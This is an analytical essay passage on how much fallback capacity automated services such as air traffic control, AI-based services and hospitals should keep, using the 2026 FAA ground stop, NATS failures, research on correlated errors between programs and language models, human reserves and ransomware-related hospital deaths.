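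According to the FAA's account, reported in Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, instability spread at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time across 17 of the 22 centres that control en route traffic, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The FAA wrote in its Q&A page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, that it acted "out of an abundance of caution". This was a reasonable decision, because radar and communications were unreliable at most of the centres. Five centres were apparently unaffected, but they could not have maintained much service on their own, because so many flights pass through several centres.

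Officials have revised their explanation of the cause. On 1 December Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, emphasised a faulty fibre-optic line, which prevented a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, from configuring itself properly. The next day Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that the contractor L3Harris had misconfigured the router, causing a "loop of data" that overwhelmed the network, according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). These accounts are compatible, but neither is final. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and after Duffy's testimony the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate the company.

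The ground stop lasted less than five hours, but the disruption continued for three days. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that it affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

The backlog formula shows why recovery takes so long. Suppose airlines have room to carry 10% more passengers than usual, and nobody gives up on their trip. Five hours of stopped departures then take 50 hours of normal flying to clear, or about three days if airports are busy for 17 hours a day. The 10% is an assumption, but the result is about the right size.

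Under the same assumptions, recovery would have taken 45 hours instead of 50 if the FAA had kept 10% of departures going. Repairing the network an hour sooner would have reduced it to 40. This is a good argument for accepting a low minimum, since running a tenth of departures instead of none makes little difference to most passengers, and a quick repair helps more. The tenth is still valuable if the operator uses it for urgent flights, such as those carrying patients or transplant organs.

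Duffy has criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem. The network stabilised once the company had blocked two sites, El Dorado and another in Amarillo, Texas. Bedford testified, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), that a technician had tried and failed to install the equipment on 21 October, then came back on 13 November and forced the change through. An operator whose fallback is to stop everything should do risky work when traffic is light, not on a Friday in November.

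Nationwide ground stops are rare. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) counts this as the second since the attacks of September 2001. But the other was in January 2023, so both came within the last four years, and it would be rash to assume that the next twenty years will pass without one.

A minimum of zero was also hard to accept politically. Days before the stop, the administration was seeking $30 billion to upgrade air traffic control. Afterwards it asked for $50 billion, an increase that members of both parties questioned. The money is for equipment that should make failures less likely, not for a larger manual operation, so even this failure did not persuade the government that it needed more people in reserve.

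### The airlines' objection

Airlines object that an operator can call almost any level of service safe if it keeps enough aircraft on the ground. One representative told the CAA's panel that safety could not excuse inefficiency, adding, "We need a functioning system that is safe." Airlines and airports often run at full capacity, and the panel agreed that traffic restrictions can overwhelm them.

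The reply is that safety must come before efficiency, and the panel agrees. This is surely right on the day of a failure. NATS had seven terminals and stored data that was going out of date, so it could not have let more aircraft take off just because the airlines had passengers waiting.

But NATS had decided how many terminals to have long before that day, and safety did not require it to stop at seven. Safety determines how much traffic a given fallback can support. The size of the fallback is mainly a question of cost, and the airlines can fairly ask NATS to justify it in pounds. NATS's claim about typing errors is the exception, because if a large manual team would make dangerous mistakes, safety also limits the size of the fallback. NATS's case therefore depends heavily on this claim, which has the least published evidence behind it.

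The airlines also have reason to distrust a cost comparison made by NATS alone. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for the 2023 failure, while the extra staff would cost six times that every year. If NATS paid for the staff itself and counted only the penalties it saved, it would break even only if a failure of that size happened every two months. In practice the airlines would probably pay, because the CAA sets NATS's charges to cover the costs it considers efficient.

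The panel compared NATS with the companies that own the cables from offshore wind farms. A cable fault can cost a wind farm all its revenue, which is far more than the cable's owner loses. The energy regulator, Ofgem, therefore puts up to half of a year of the owner's revenue at risk, spread over as many as five years. NATS's maximum penalty for delays is 1.25% of its "determined costs", the main part of the revenue that the CAA allows it. The panel considered this modest and recommended that the CAA look at strengthening NATS's incentives to provide a service that is resilient as well as safe.

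Heavier penalties would not necessarily give the airlines a larger manual team. If NATS had to bear more of the cost of a failure, it might well still consider typists a bad investment and spend the money on engineers or a second automated system.

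## The case for a second automated system as the backup

A second automated system can provide far more capacity than a larger manual team. NATS's manual fallback handles roughly 8% of the flight plans in a typical busy hour, and tripling the team would raise that to about 25%. A backup computer running at half the speed of the main one would provide 50% and would not need a shift roster or regular practice.

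The argument gets stronger as the gap between machine and human capacity grows. A manual fallback that handles 8% of cases can at least cover the urgent ones. One that handles 0.1% may not cover even those, and only another machine can keep the service useful to most of the people who depend on it.

NATS had a second automated system in August 2023, and it shut down within seconds of the first. A backup is only useful if it can survive whatever stopped the main system. The options for a backup are an identical copy, a system built differently, an older and simpler system kept running, and, for services that run on AI, a model from another supplier.

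### An identical copy

An identical copy is the easiest backup to build, and it works well when equipment breaks. NATS's two flight-plan systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, so a burnt-out power supply would have stopped only one. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the CAA's panel that the backup was mainly for hardware faults and broken connections to other systems.

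But both systems ran the same software, so the flight plan that stopped the main system also stopped the backup. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables both a system and its backup.

A small design change might have prevented it. The backup could have refused any message that had just shut down the main system, leaving staff with one flight plan to sort out by hand. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with the panel that, with hindsight, the designers should have prevented such data from reaching the backup. This safeguard only works if the bad input shuts down the main system immediately, because if it corrupts the data gradually, nobody knows which message to hold back.

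### The radar fault of July 2025

A backup worked better for NATS on 30 July 2025, when a radar-related fault at Swanwick affected most of England and Wales. NATS resolved the fault by "quickly switching to the back up system" and reduced traffic in the meantime, according to a spokeswoman quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Air-Traffic Outage Caused by Radar Canceled 150 Flights* (2025). International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years* reports that NATS announced the limits at 16:06 and said at 16:25 that its engineers had restored the system. The fault lasted about 20 minutes, and airlines cancelled more than 150 flights. In August 2023 the automation was down for almost six hours, and about 1,900 fewer flights than forecast used UK airspace.

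The two incidents look much more alike when measured per minute of failure. The UK lost at least seven flights a minute in 2025 and between five and six in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 figure includes flights that went around the UK, and stored data kept traffic moving for the first few hours of that failure. But it suggests that the radar backup helped by ending the failure quickly, and that NATS still had to cut traffic sharply during the switch. The backup could also sustain the service afterwards, since controllers kept using it while the investigation continued, according to a news agency report carried by Newswav, *Air traffic control glitch was caused by radar problem* (2025).

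This is good evidence for having a backup but weak evidence for building it differently from the main system. NATS had told the CAA's panel that it uses diverse software for radar, so the backup may have run a different program. But NATS did not identify the fault in its statement, and if the fault was in the hardware, an identical copy of the main system would have worked just as well.

### What independence would be worth

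Suppose the main system and the backup each fail on 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is 100 cases in a million. If some of their failures have a shared cause, the rate is approximately:

P(both fail) = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

where p is the failure rate of each system and s is the share of its failures that come from causes common to both. For a million cases and p = 1%, this gives:

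| Share of failures with a common cause (s) | Cases on which both systems fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | about 1,080 |
| 50% | about 5,030 |
| 100% (an identical copy given the same bad input) | 10,000 |

When the two systems share only a tenth of their failures, they fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. More than nine tenths of those joint failures come from shared causes, so removing a shared cause helps much more than fixing faults that only one system has.

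Even at 10%, the backup reduces the service's failures from 10,000 cases to 1,080. An operator that assumes independence will badly overestimate how reliable the pair is, but rejecting a backup because it isn't fully independent is also a mistake.

### A system built differently

A diverse backup does the same job as the main system with a different program. The panel asked NATS why its flight-plan system didn't have one. NATS replied that the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring the safety of a second program. It pays that cost for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any other air traffic provider with diverse software for flight plans, so NATS had no working example to copy. The lack of examples doesn't show that the idea is bad, since other providers may also bear little of the cost of a failure.

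In its fourth recommendation, R4, the panel asked NATS to review its policy on software diversity and to explain, with evidence, which of its systems have diverse software and which do not. NATS could have satisfied R4 by justifying the identical backup, without building anything. The CAA listed R4 as complete in December 2025 but did not describe what NATS had concluded.

The panel's account of NATS's objection gives no price for a second program, but its value can be roughly estimated. If a failure as costly as the one in 2023 happens once every nine years, the average loss is about £8 million to £11 million a year. A diverse backup that prevented half of those losses would be worth £4 million to £5.5 million a year. That could plausibly pay for a second program, but NATS would also have to update and recheck it whenever the airspace changed. AI has made the programming much cheaper, as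 Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but NATS would still have to integrate the program and assure its safety.

The estimate depends on how many failures two separately written programs would share. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that uses radar reflections to determine whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

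Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code calculates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults tended to be subtle. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all appeared at both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

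Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment's main result held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language or AI supplier did not reliably prevent this mistake.

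Ron and colleagues also found a substantial benefit from having three programs vote on each answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because a single very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and two good programs easily outvote a bad one. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical faulty program did alone.

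In both experiments, programmers tended to go wrong on the same difficult parts of the problem. NATS's design document had covered duplicate waypoints, but Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that its programmers missed the logic partly because the coding was more complex than they had expected. A second team might have got the logic right, but it would have faced the same complexity.

### An older, simpler system kept running

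An operator can avoid writing a second program by keeping its previous one. If NATS had kept the 2018 version of its flight-plan software running as the backup, that version might have taken over within seconds in August 2023. But both versions would have needed an update when the airspace changed in 2021, which could have introduced the same fault into both.

Old software can also contain faults that years of good service have not revealed. On 8 September 2026 NATS's flight-data system failed, and NATS (2026) reported handling 6,094 flights instead of the roughly 8,000 it had expected. According to Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*, the cause was a defect in legacy software that could corrupt flight data only during a window of about one millisecond. A fault that depends on such precise timing is very hard to find by testing.

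When automatic processing stops, staff type flight plans into NAS, the same system that failed. A fault in NAS can therefore disable the manual fallback along with the automation. Shared networks carry the same risk, as the US ground stop of November 2026 showed. An operator that wants an independent backup has to check both programs and everything the two systems rely on.

Some designs keep the simpler system in charge all the time. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, describe a traffic-signal controller in which a language model turns written instructions, such as a request to clear the way for an ambulance, into priorities, and a separate controller chooses the signals. This is a sensible way to add AI to an essential service because the junction can keep working if the language model fails, although operators lose the ability to change its priorities in plain language.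 Payra and colleagues tested the design in simulations of four junctions in Kolkata, so its reliability on real streets is unknown.

In hurricane forecasting, falling back to an older system reduces accuracy rather than volume. AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. DeepMind published the model in *Nature* in August 2026, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools.

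If the model became unavailable, forecasters could still issue just as many forecasts using the older models that simulate the physics of the atmosphere. But they would have to wait roughly a day longer for the same accuracy. For a coastal town, that could mean a day less to evacuate, or an order to evacuate a larger area because the storm's path is less certain. A minimum stated in forecasts per day would not reflect this loss.

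The two kinds of model work very differently, which makes them a promising pair. But both need observations of the current weather, so a loss of satellite data could harm both. The physics models are also expensive to run, and a weather agency that rarely relied on them might be tempted to stop running them.

### A second AI model from another supplier

A service that runs on a rented AI model may need only minutes to switch to another supplier if the operator has prepared for it. Switching is a good defence against an outage at the first supplier, provided the two suppliers don't share data centres or a network. The operator should also reserve capacity, because if a large supplier goes down, its customers may all turn to the same few competitors, which then have to limit demand.

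A second model is less helpful when the first one is working but gives wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the first leaderboard it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

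Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A second model may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that better models still make. At the Helm rate, an operator that compares two models and sends their disagreements to a person would overlook 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

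Kim and colleagues' main figures don't show how often the backup fails when the main model does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models' errors directly, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. Across 15 models on a mixture of tests, the average was 0.53 for two models from the same supplier and 0.46 for two from different suppliers. For two models that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is

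p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation. This comes to 0.53% with one supplier and 0.46% with two, compared with 0.01% if the errors were independent. On these figures, the second supplier's model would repeat nearly half of the first one's errors, and changing supplier would make only a small difference. The models Chen tested were wrong far more often than 1% of the time, so the correlation may be different in a service where errors are rare.

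Adding more suppliers has limits too. Chen tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on just 17 problems, but the gap suggests that all the models get some problems wrong for a common reason. Choosing among the models' answers can't help with those problems.

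Voting has also failed to beat the best single model in tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a popular wrong answer often won the vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models writing programs, where no combination beat the best model. Combining different models did help more than combining several outputs of one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same model again with a reworded prompt is a poor substitute for a backup.

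These results count less against a standby model than against voting. A standby takes over when the main model is unavailable, and the alternative may be a few people handling a small fraction of the cases. A model that is right 84% of the time could then be very useful for sorting customer enquiries. But it could be dangerous for choosing drug doses, especially since *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that all three models in a group often made the same high-risk errors.

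An operator can choose a second model by testing each candidate on cases the main model got wrong, instead of relying on general tests. If a candidate fails on 90 of 200 such cases, it would have gotten the other 110 right. The 90 it fails on still need a person to handle them, or a rule that stops the service from acting on them.

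## The case for keeping more human capacity or limiting dependence

Cases that every automated system gets wrong still need people, but a contingency plan may rely on staff the operator no longer employs. A plan to handle at least 20 cases an hour won't work if the clerks have left, and it will help very few people if the service has grown far beyond that volume. On this view, an operator should either pay for a fallback that works or stop growing before it becomes too large to recover from a failure.

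Keeping more human capacity and limiting dependence are separate proposals. Paying for more human capacity raises the level of service the fallback can deliver and lets the service keep growing. Limiting dependence leaves that level unchanged and restricts how much work the automation takes on. For instance, a hospital could employ five more radiologists, or it could decline to take more scans than its present radiologists could catch up on after an outage.

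### What a working human fallback requires

Shelby sets three conditions for counting people as a fallback for an AI system. The manual process must have staff, they must still be able to do the work without the AI, and they must practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if a firm has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate.

One of Shelby's examples is a payments firm that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm scraps the rules, it has no fallback. Shelby suggests the firm might maintain a set of rules in reserve, so the doctrine does not always require more people.

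The firm pays for all this, and under British rules a named senior manager is accountable for the service. Shelby thinks a manager who can't describe the fallback for a critical AI system is failing in that duty. A practical test would be to switch off the AI assistant on an ordinary weekday and count the calls the contact centre answers.

The doctrine is hard to dispute, but it gives little guidance on the minimum capacity a fallback should have. NATS's seven terminals would probably have satisfied it, because staff already used them to correct rejected flight plans, yet their capacity was very small.

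### A reserve of critical workers

A firm can keep its own staff's skills fresh, but it can't sustain a whole profession. Price (2026) argues in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the US research organisation RAND, that governments should sustain professions. Nobody knows when AI will take over a given job. If people expect it soon, they won't spend years training for that job, and employers and governments may stop funding the training. The workers could then disappear before the automation is ready.

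In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" and add that it reinforces itself, because a shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

Price's historical example is COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use and few new programmers learn. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Those programmers were available because an earlier generation had learned COBOL for ordinary careers. A profession that stops training people will eventually have no retired members to call. But Price acknowledges that the states could also have avoided the problem by replacing the old systems, so the example supports modernising as much as keeping a reserve of programmers.

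Price wants state and federal policymakers to preserve essential skills, probably through programmes for training, recording knowledge and keeping workers in practice. Taxpayers would presumably bear much of the cost. Public funding makes sense because a firm that trains more people than it needs may lose them to a competitor. But a public reserve of skilled workers also gives firms an excuse to cut their own staff. A levy on the firms that would rely on the reserve could make them less likely to do so.

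*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) proposes putting more of the burden on employers. Firms would keep hiring juniors, disclose what they spend on training, and get preference in procurement if they maintain apprenticeships. Customers would pay some of the cost through higher prices.

A government has to train people to run a service by hand before the automated system fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which considers how much human skill to retain for catching errors, makes a similar point that training can't protect decisions made before it takes effect. If a reserve of 50 people loses a tenth of its members each year and a replacement takes two years to train, about ten people need to be in training at any time. If training stops for five years, about 30 members remain, and only about 24 are left two years later when the next recruits qualify.

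The right size for a reserve of human capacity is still an open question. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a "Strategic Human Capacity Reserve" and calls for further study of which threats to prepare for, how to measure skill, and what policy to adopt.

### Keeping the reserve in practice

One objection to keeping reserve staff is that they will sit idle and forget how to do the job. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this worry mathematically and finds that, in the long run, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable because they never practise. It recommends "fire drills", in which people do the work themselves.

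Drills need not take much staff time. The ten clerks in the earlier example can together handle 20 cases an hour. If each spends a tenth of the day on live cases, they handle two of the 90 that arrive each hour, and the practice takes the equivalent of one clerk's time. They can spend the rest of the day on other work, provided they can drop it at short notice. The operator also learns every day how fast they work.

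This disadvantages the customers whose cases the clerks handle. In medicine, if the machine is more accurate, a patient may reasonably object to getting a worse diagnosis so that a doctor can maintain their skills. The doctor could instead read scans that the machine also analyzes, without seeing its result, and the hospital could compare the two before acting. The amount of practice needed depends on how quickly the skill fades.

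### The recovery-time argument

Well-practised staff are still no help if a failure leaves them too little time to act. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out a model in which automation shortens the time available for recovery and lengthens the time people need. It works as follows:

1. Automation increases the capacity of the airspace, so aircraft may fly closer together. If it merely smooths out local bunching, the overall density may not change.
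2. It allows routes tailored to each aircraft, which makes the traffic more complex and less consistent from day to day.
3. Denser traffic takes more effort to monitor. Together with the added complexity, this leaves controllers less aware of what is happening in their airspace.
4. Controllers also lose manual skills that they no longer use.
5. With less awareness and less skill, they take longer to respond to a failure.
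6. With aircraft closer together, they have less time to respond and fewer safe ways to do it.

Safety then depends on the margin between the two times:

margin = time available − time needed

Some invented numbers show how quickly the margin can disappear. Suppose one aircraft is catching up with another at 60 knots, or one nautical mile a minute, and that controllers respond more slowly as the automation does more:

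| Spacing when the automation fails | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 4 nautical miles | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 3 nautical miles | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | None |

With these numbers, a service would have to keep aircraft more than 3 miles apart even while the automation was working in order to survive its failure. If the slowest controllers took twice as long as typical controllers, 4 miles would also be too close. The National Research Council warns that planning for the median response time can have very different implications from planning for the longest.

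The Council described its curve for recovery time as plausible but hypothetical. It was confident that unused skills fade, but did not know by how much in air traffic control. It also accepted that some automation helps people recover. For example, a display that projects flight paths ahead could make controllers more aware of the traffic. The model is therefore a reason to test recovery times before increasing traffic, but it isn't enough on its own to set a limit on traffic.

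The case for keeping more human capacity also applies to some failures much more than others. In August 2023, NATS's controllers still had radar and stored flight data, so they had plenty of time. They would have had far less time if they had lost a tool that kept closely spaced aircraft apart.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply a similar principle to other infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They would allow AI more autonomy only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. But for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, where no person could react fast enough, they accept full automation with built-in safety limits. This seems right, since a strict rule that people must be able to take over such tasks would forbid automating them.

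### What a limit costs

Limiting dependence means giving up some benefit every day to reduce the harm from a rare failure. For example, keeping a line of aircraft flying at 200 knots 5 miles apart, instead of reducing the gap to 3, means handling 40 an hour instead of 67. That is a large loss, but it could be worth accepting if the alternative is a collision.

Capping demand is much harder to justify where a failure only makes people wait. In the earlier backlog example, demand was 90 cases an hour and a three-hour failure caused 2,520 case-hours of waiting. Capping demand at 80 would reduce that to 1,080. But with one such failure a year, the operator would turn away 87,600 cases a year to save 1,440 case-hours of waiting, or about 60 cases for each case-hour saved. Expanding the automation's capacity from 100 cases an hour to 112 would shorten the recovery from 21 hours to about nine and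 a half without turning anyone away.

The case for a limit is strongest when the service can't safely drop work it has already accepted. Even then, the operator may be able to find a way to gain time instead of imposing a limit. For example, a simple backup that only spread aircraft out could make closer spacing safe, if it were independent of the system that failed.

Competition is another difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that hand more control to AI. Similarly, if a bank turned away customers to stay within its manual capacity, those customers would move to a bank with no such limit. The limit would reduce the careful bank's market share but do little to reduce anyone's dependence.

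A regulator can prevent this by applying the limit to every firm. Doing so would be easiest in a service with no direct competitor, such as NATS's control of en route airspace, and hardest where customers can switch to a supplier abroad. Competition also does less damage when failures are common enough for customers to notice which firms kept working, but the failures that most need a fallback are often too rare for that.

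### Manual control of the power grid

The United States has tried to encourage manual control in the energy industry. In December 2015 a cyberattack in Ukraine cut off electricity to more than 225,000 people for several hours. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the bill of that name, notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did, and that the attack "could well have been worse".

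To learn from this, the bill's sponsors proposed studying "retro" technology to isolate the grid's most important controls, including procedures that operators would carry out by hand, according to Utility Dive. Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) describes an earlier version of the bill that covered analogue, non-digital and physical systems. A hand-operated switch is a very good diverse backup against hackers because it has no software to attack.

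The programme was modest. The 2019 bill provided for a two-year pilot at the national laboratories, which utilities could join voluntarily. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, and gave the government no new power to regulate. Congress included the programme in the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year.

The results had more to do with secure design than with manual operation. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) lists 20 new categories of security weakness, a set of reference designs, a guide to more than 75 standards, and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing equipment to limit the damage an attack can do. By 2024, cyber-informed engineering had become an industry-led practice, according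 to the department's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024). This work is useful, but none of it requires utilities to keep manual switches or staff who know how to use them.

Newer guidance comes closer to setting a minimum for fallback capacity. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help essential services keep running when they disconnect from outside networks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to run this way "for weeks to months", and to practise switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

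In July CISA (2026) published more detailed advice with Australia and other partners. In its version, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells operators to identify critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and to set a target based on what those customers need. A power company would state this target in megawatts, and a water company in millions of gallons a day. Customers' needs are a better basis for setting a floor than what existing staff can do.

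The guidance warns that isolation takes time and money to prepare, and that isolated systems may miss security updates. Operators would have to pay for the preparation and would probably recover some of the cost from their customers. A company could also meet the target for its critical customers while leaving most households without power, so even this approach sets a low minimum for nearly everyone else.

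### The ability to refuse

A utility that can run by hand can disconnect a computer system it no longer trusts. This is a reason to keep human capacity even if the automation never breaks down.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, people lose that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also think people may eventually be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

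The same reasoning applies to a single service. A hospital that can't read scans without an AI model has little bargaining power if the supplier doubles the price or releases a new version that the doctors distrust. It can threaten to switch the model off, but the supplier knows it won't. The amount of work the hospital can do in fallback mode therefore affects how it and the supplier deal with each other even while everything is working.

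Having a fallback mode may also affect whether officials act in an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown of infrastructure if they know the harm will be manageable. This is plausible. The FAA could order the ground stop of November 2026 knowing that aircraft can wait safely before takeoff. An official who expected a shutdown to kill hospital patients would hesitate much longer.

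But an organization needs a far better fallback to refuse a system than to survive an outage. At the rates in the backlog example, a hospital that took 30 days to replace its supplier would have 50,400 cases waiting, and the restored service would need 210 days to clear them. The hospital's threat to switch off the system is credible only if the 20 cases an hour that staff can still handle include everything urgent, and the other 70 can wait for months or go elsewhere.

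A second AI supplier is a cheaper way to gain leverage over the first, and is probably enough in a dispute about price. It helps much less if the hospital has come to distrust AI models in general, or if both suppliers' models share the fault that worries the doctors. In those cases the hospital needs people, or a simpler machine that its staff understand.

Even a good human reserve would restore only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. It would let people do without the machines for a while, which gives them power as customers, but it would not make companies or governments need their labour again. If the ten clerks who spend a tenth of their day on live cases went on strike, the automation would take over their two cases an hour and the service would continue.

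## How much harm a service does while it runs at the minimum

Reserve staff are worth paying for only if the service does serious harm without them. NATS's failure in August 2023 was expensive but caused no reported safety incident. If every service could fail that safely, a low minimum level of service would be enough. Hospitals are the best place to test this because researchers have measured how many more patients die when a hospital loses its computers.

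### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays the attacker. A hospital under attack may have to go back to paper, sometimes for weeks. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

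These hospitals kept running at about 80% of normal volume but seem to have given their patients worse care. NATS cut traffic to a far lower share of normal, which its staff could handle safely, and apparently hurt nobody. A minimum stated only in cases per hour would make the hospitals look much better prepared than NATS.

An earlier manuscript of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, explains the method. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the harm. McGlave and colleagues therefore calculated:

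effect = (deaths among patients present at the attack − deaths among earlier patients) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at comparison hospitals

The manuscript's estimate of the increase in deaths depends on the comparison group. The increase was 21% relative to other hospitals in the same state, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 36% relative to hospitals that were attacked more than five weeks later. Neither comparison is ideal. Attacked hospitals are larger and less often rural than others in their state, and the second comparison is less reliable because most of the attacks came late in the study period. The published figures are close to the higher estimate.

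Before the attacks, 3–4% of these patients died in hospital. A 34–38% increase in that rate is therefore roughly one extra death for every 70 to 90 patients already in hospital when the attack began.

In the manuscript, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which makes the increase in hospital deaths harder to interpret. If the 30-day measure includes people who died in hospital, as it seems to, some of the extra deaths may have been of patients who would otherwise have died a few weeks later at home or in a hospice. Or the 30-day figure may be too noisy to show a difference of this size.

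Other results suggest that the disruption caused deaths. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose by 36–55%. Across all the attacks, deaths among Black patients rose by 62–73%. Deaths rose less among patients who arrived during the first week of an attack, by roughly 13–15%, than among those already there. The hospital could send some new patients elsewhere, but it still had to care for those already in its beds. The comparison between new and existing patients is less reliable than the others, because an attacked hospital probably also changed which patients it accepted.

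### Separating paper working from the attack

These figures overstate the harm caused by paper records alone, because an attack can also disable scanners, drug dispensers, patient monitors and phones. Some treatments then stop altogether, however well staff work on paper. Outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, about twice the fall in patient volume.

The number of clinicians treating patients did not fall relative to the comparison hospitals. There were a fifth fewer patients, so each clinician had fewer to look after, but more of those patients died. Insurance claims don't record nurses' hours, so this is only a rough measure of staffing. But it suggests that the hospitals were shorter on information and equipment than on staff. If so, a way to read the patients' records would have helped more than a larger reserve of staff.

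SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, reports that hospital staff working on paper may not know which medicines a patient takes or is allergic to, that someone has to carry laboratory results by hand, and that nurses can't monitor patients remotely. Some of this is unavoidable, since carrying results on paper is slower than sending them over a network. But a hospital could keep medicine and allergy information available by printing a summary for each inpatient every night, or by storing one on a computer with no connection to the main network. These summaries would soon go out of date, like NATS's stored flight plans, but the allergies recorded in them would still be useful the next morning.

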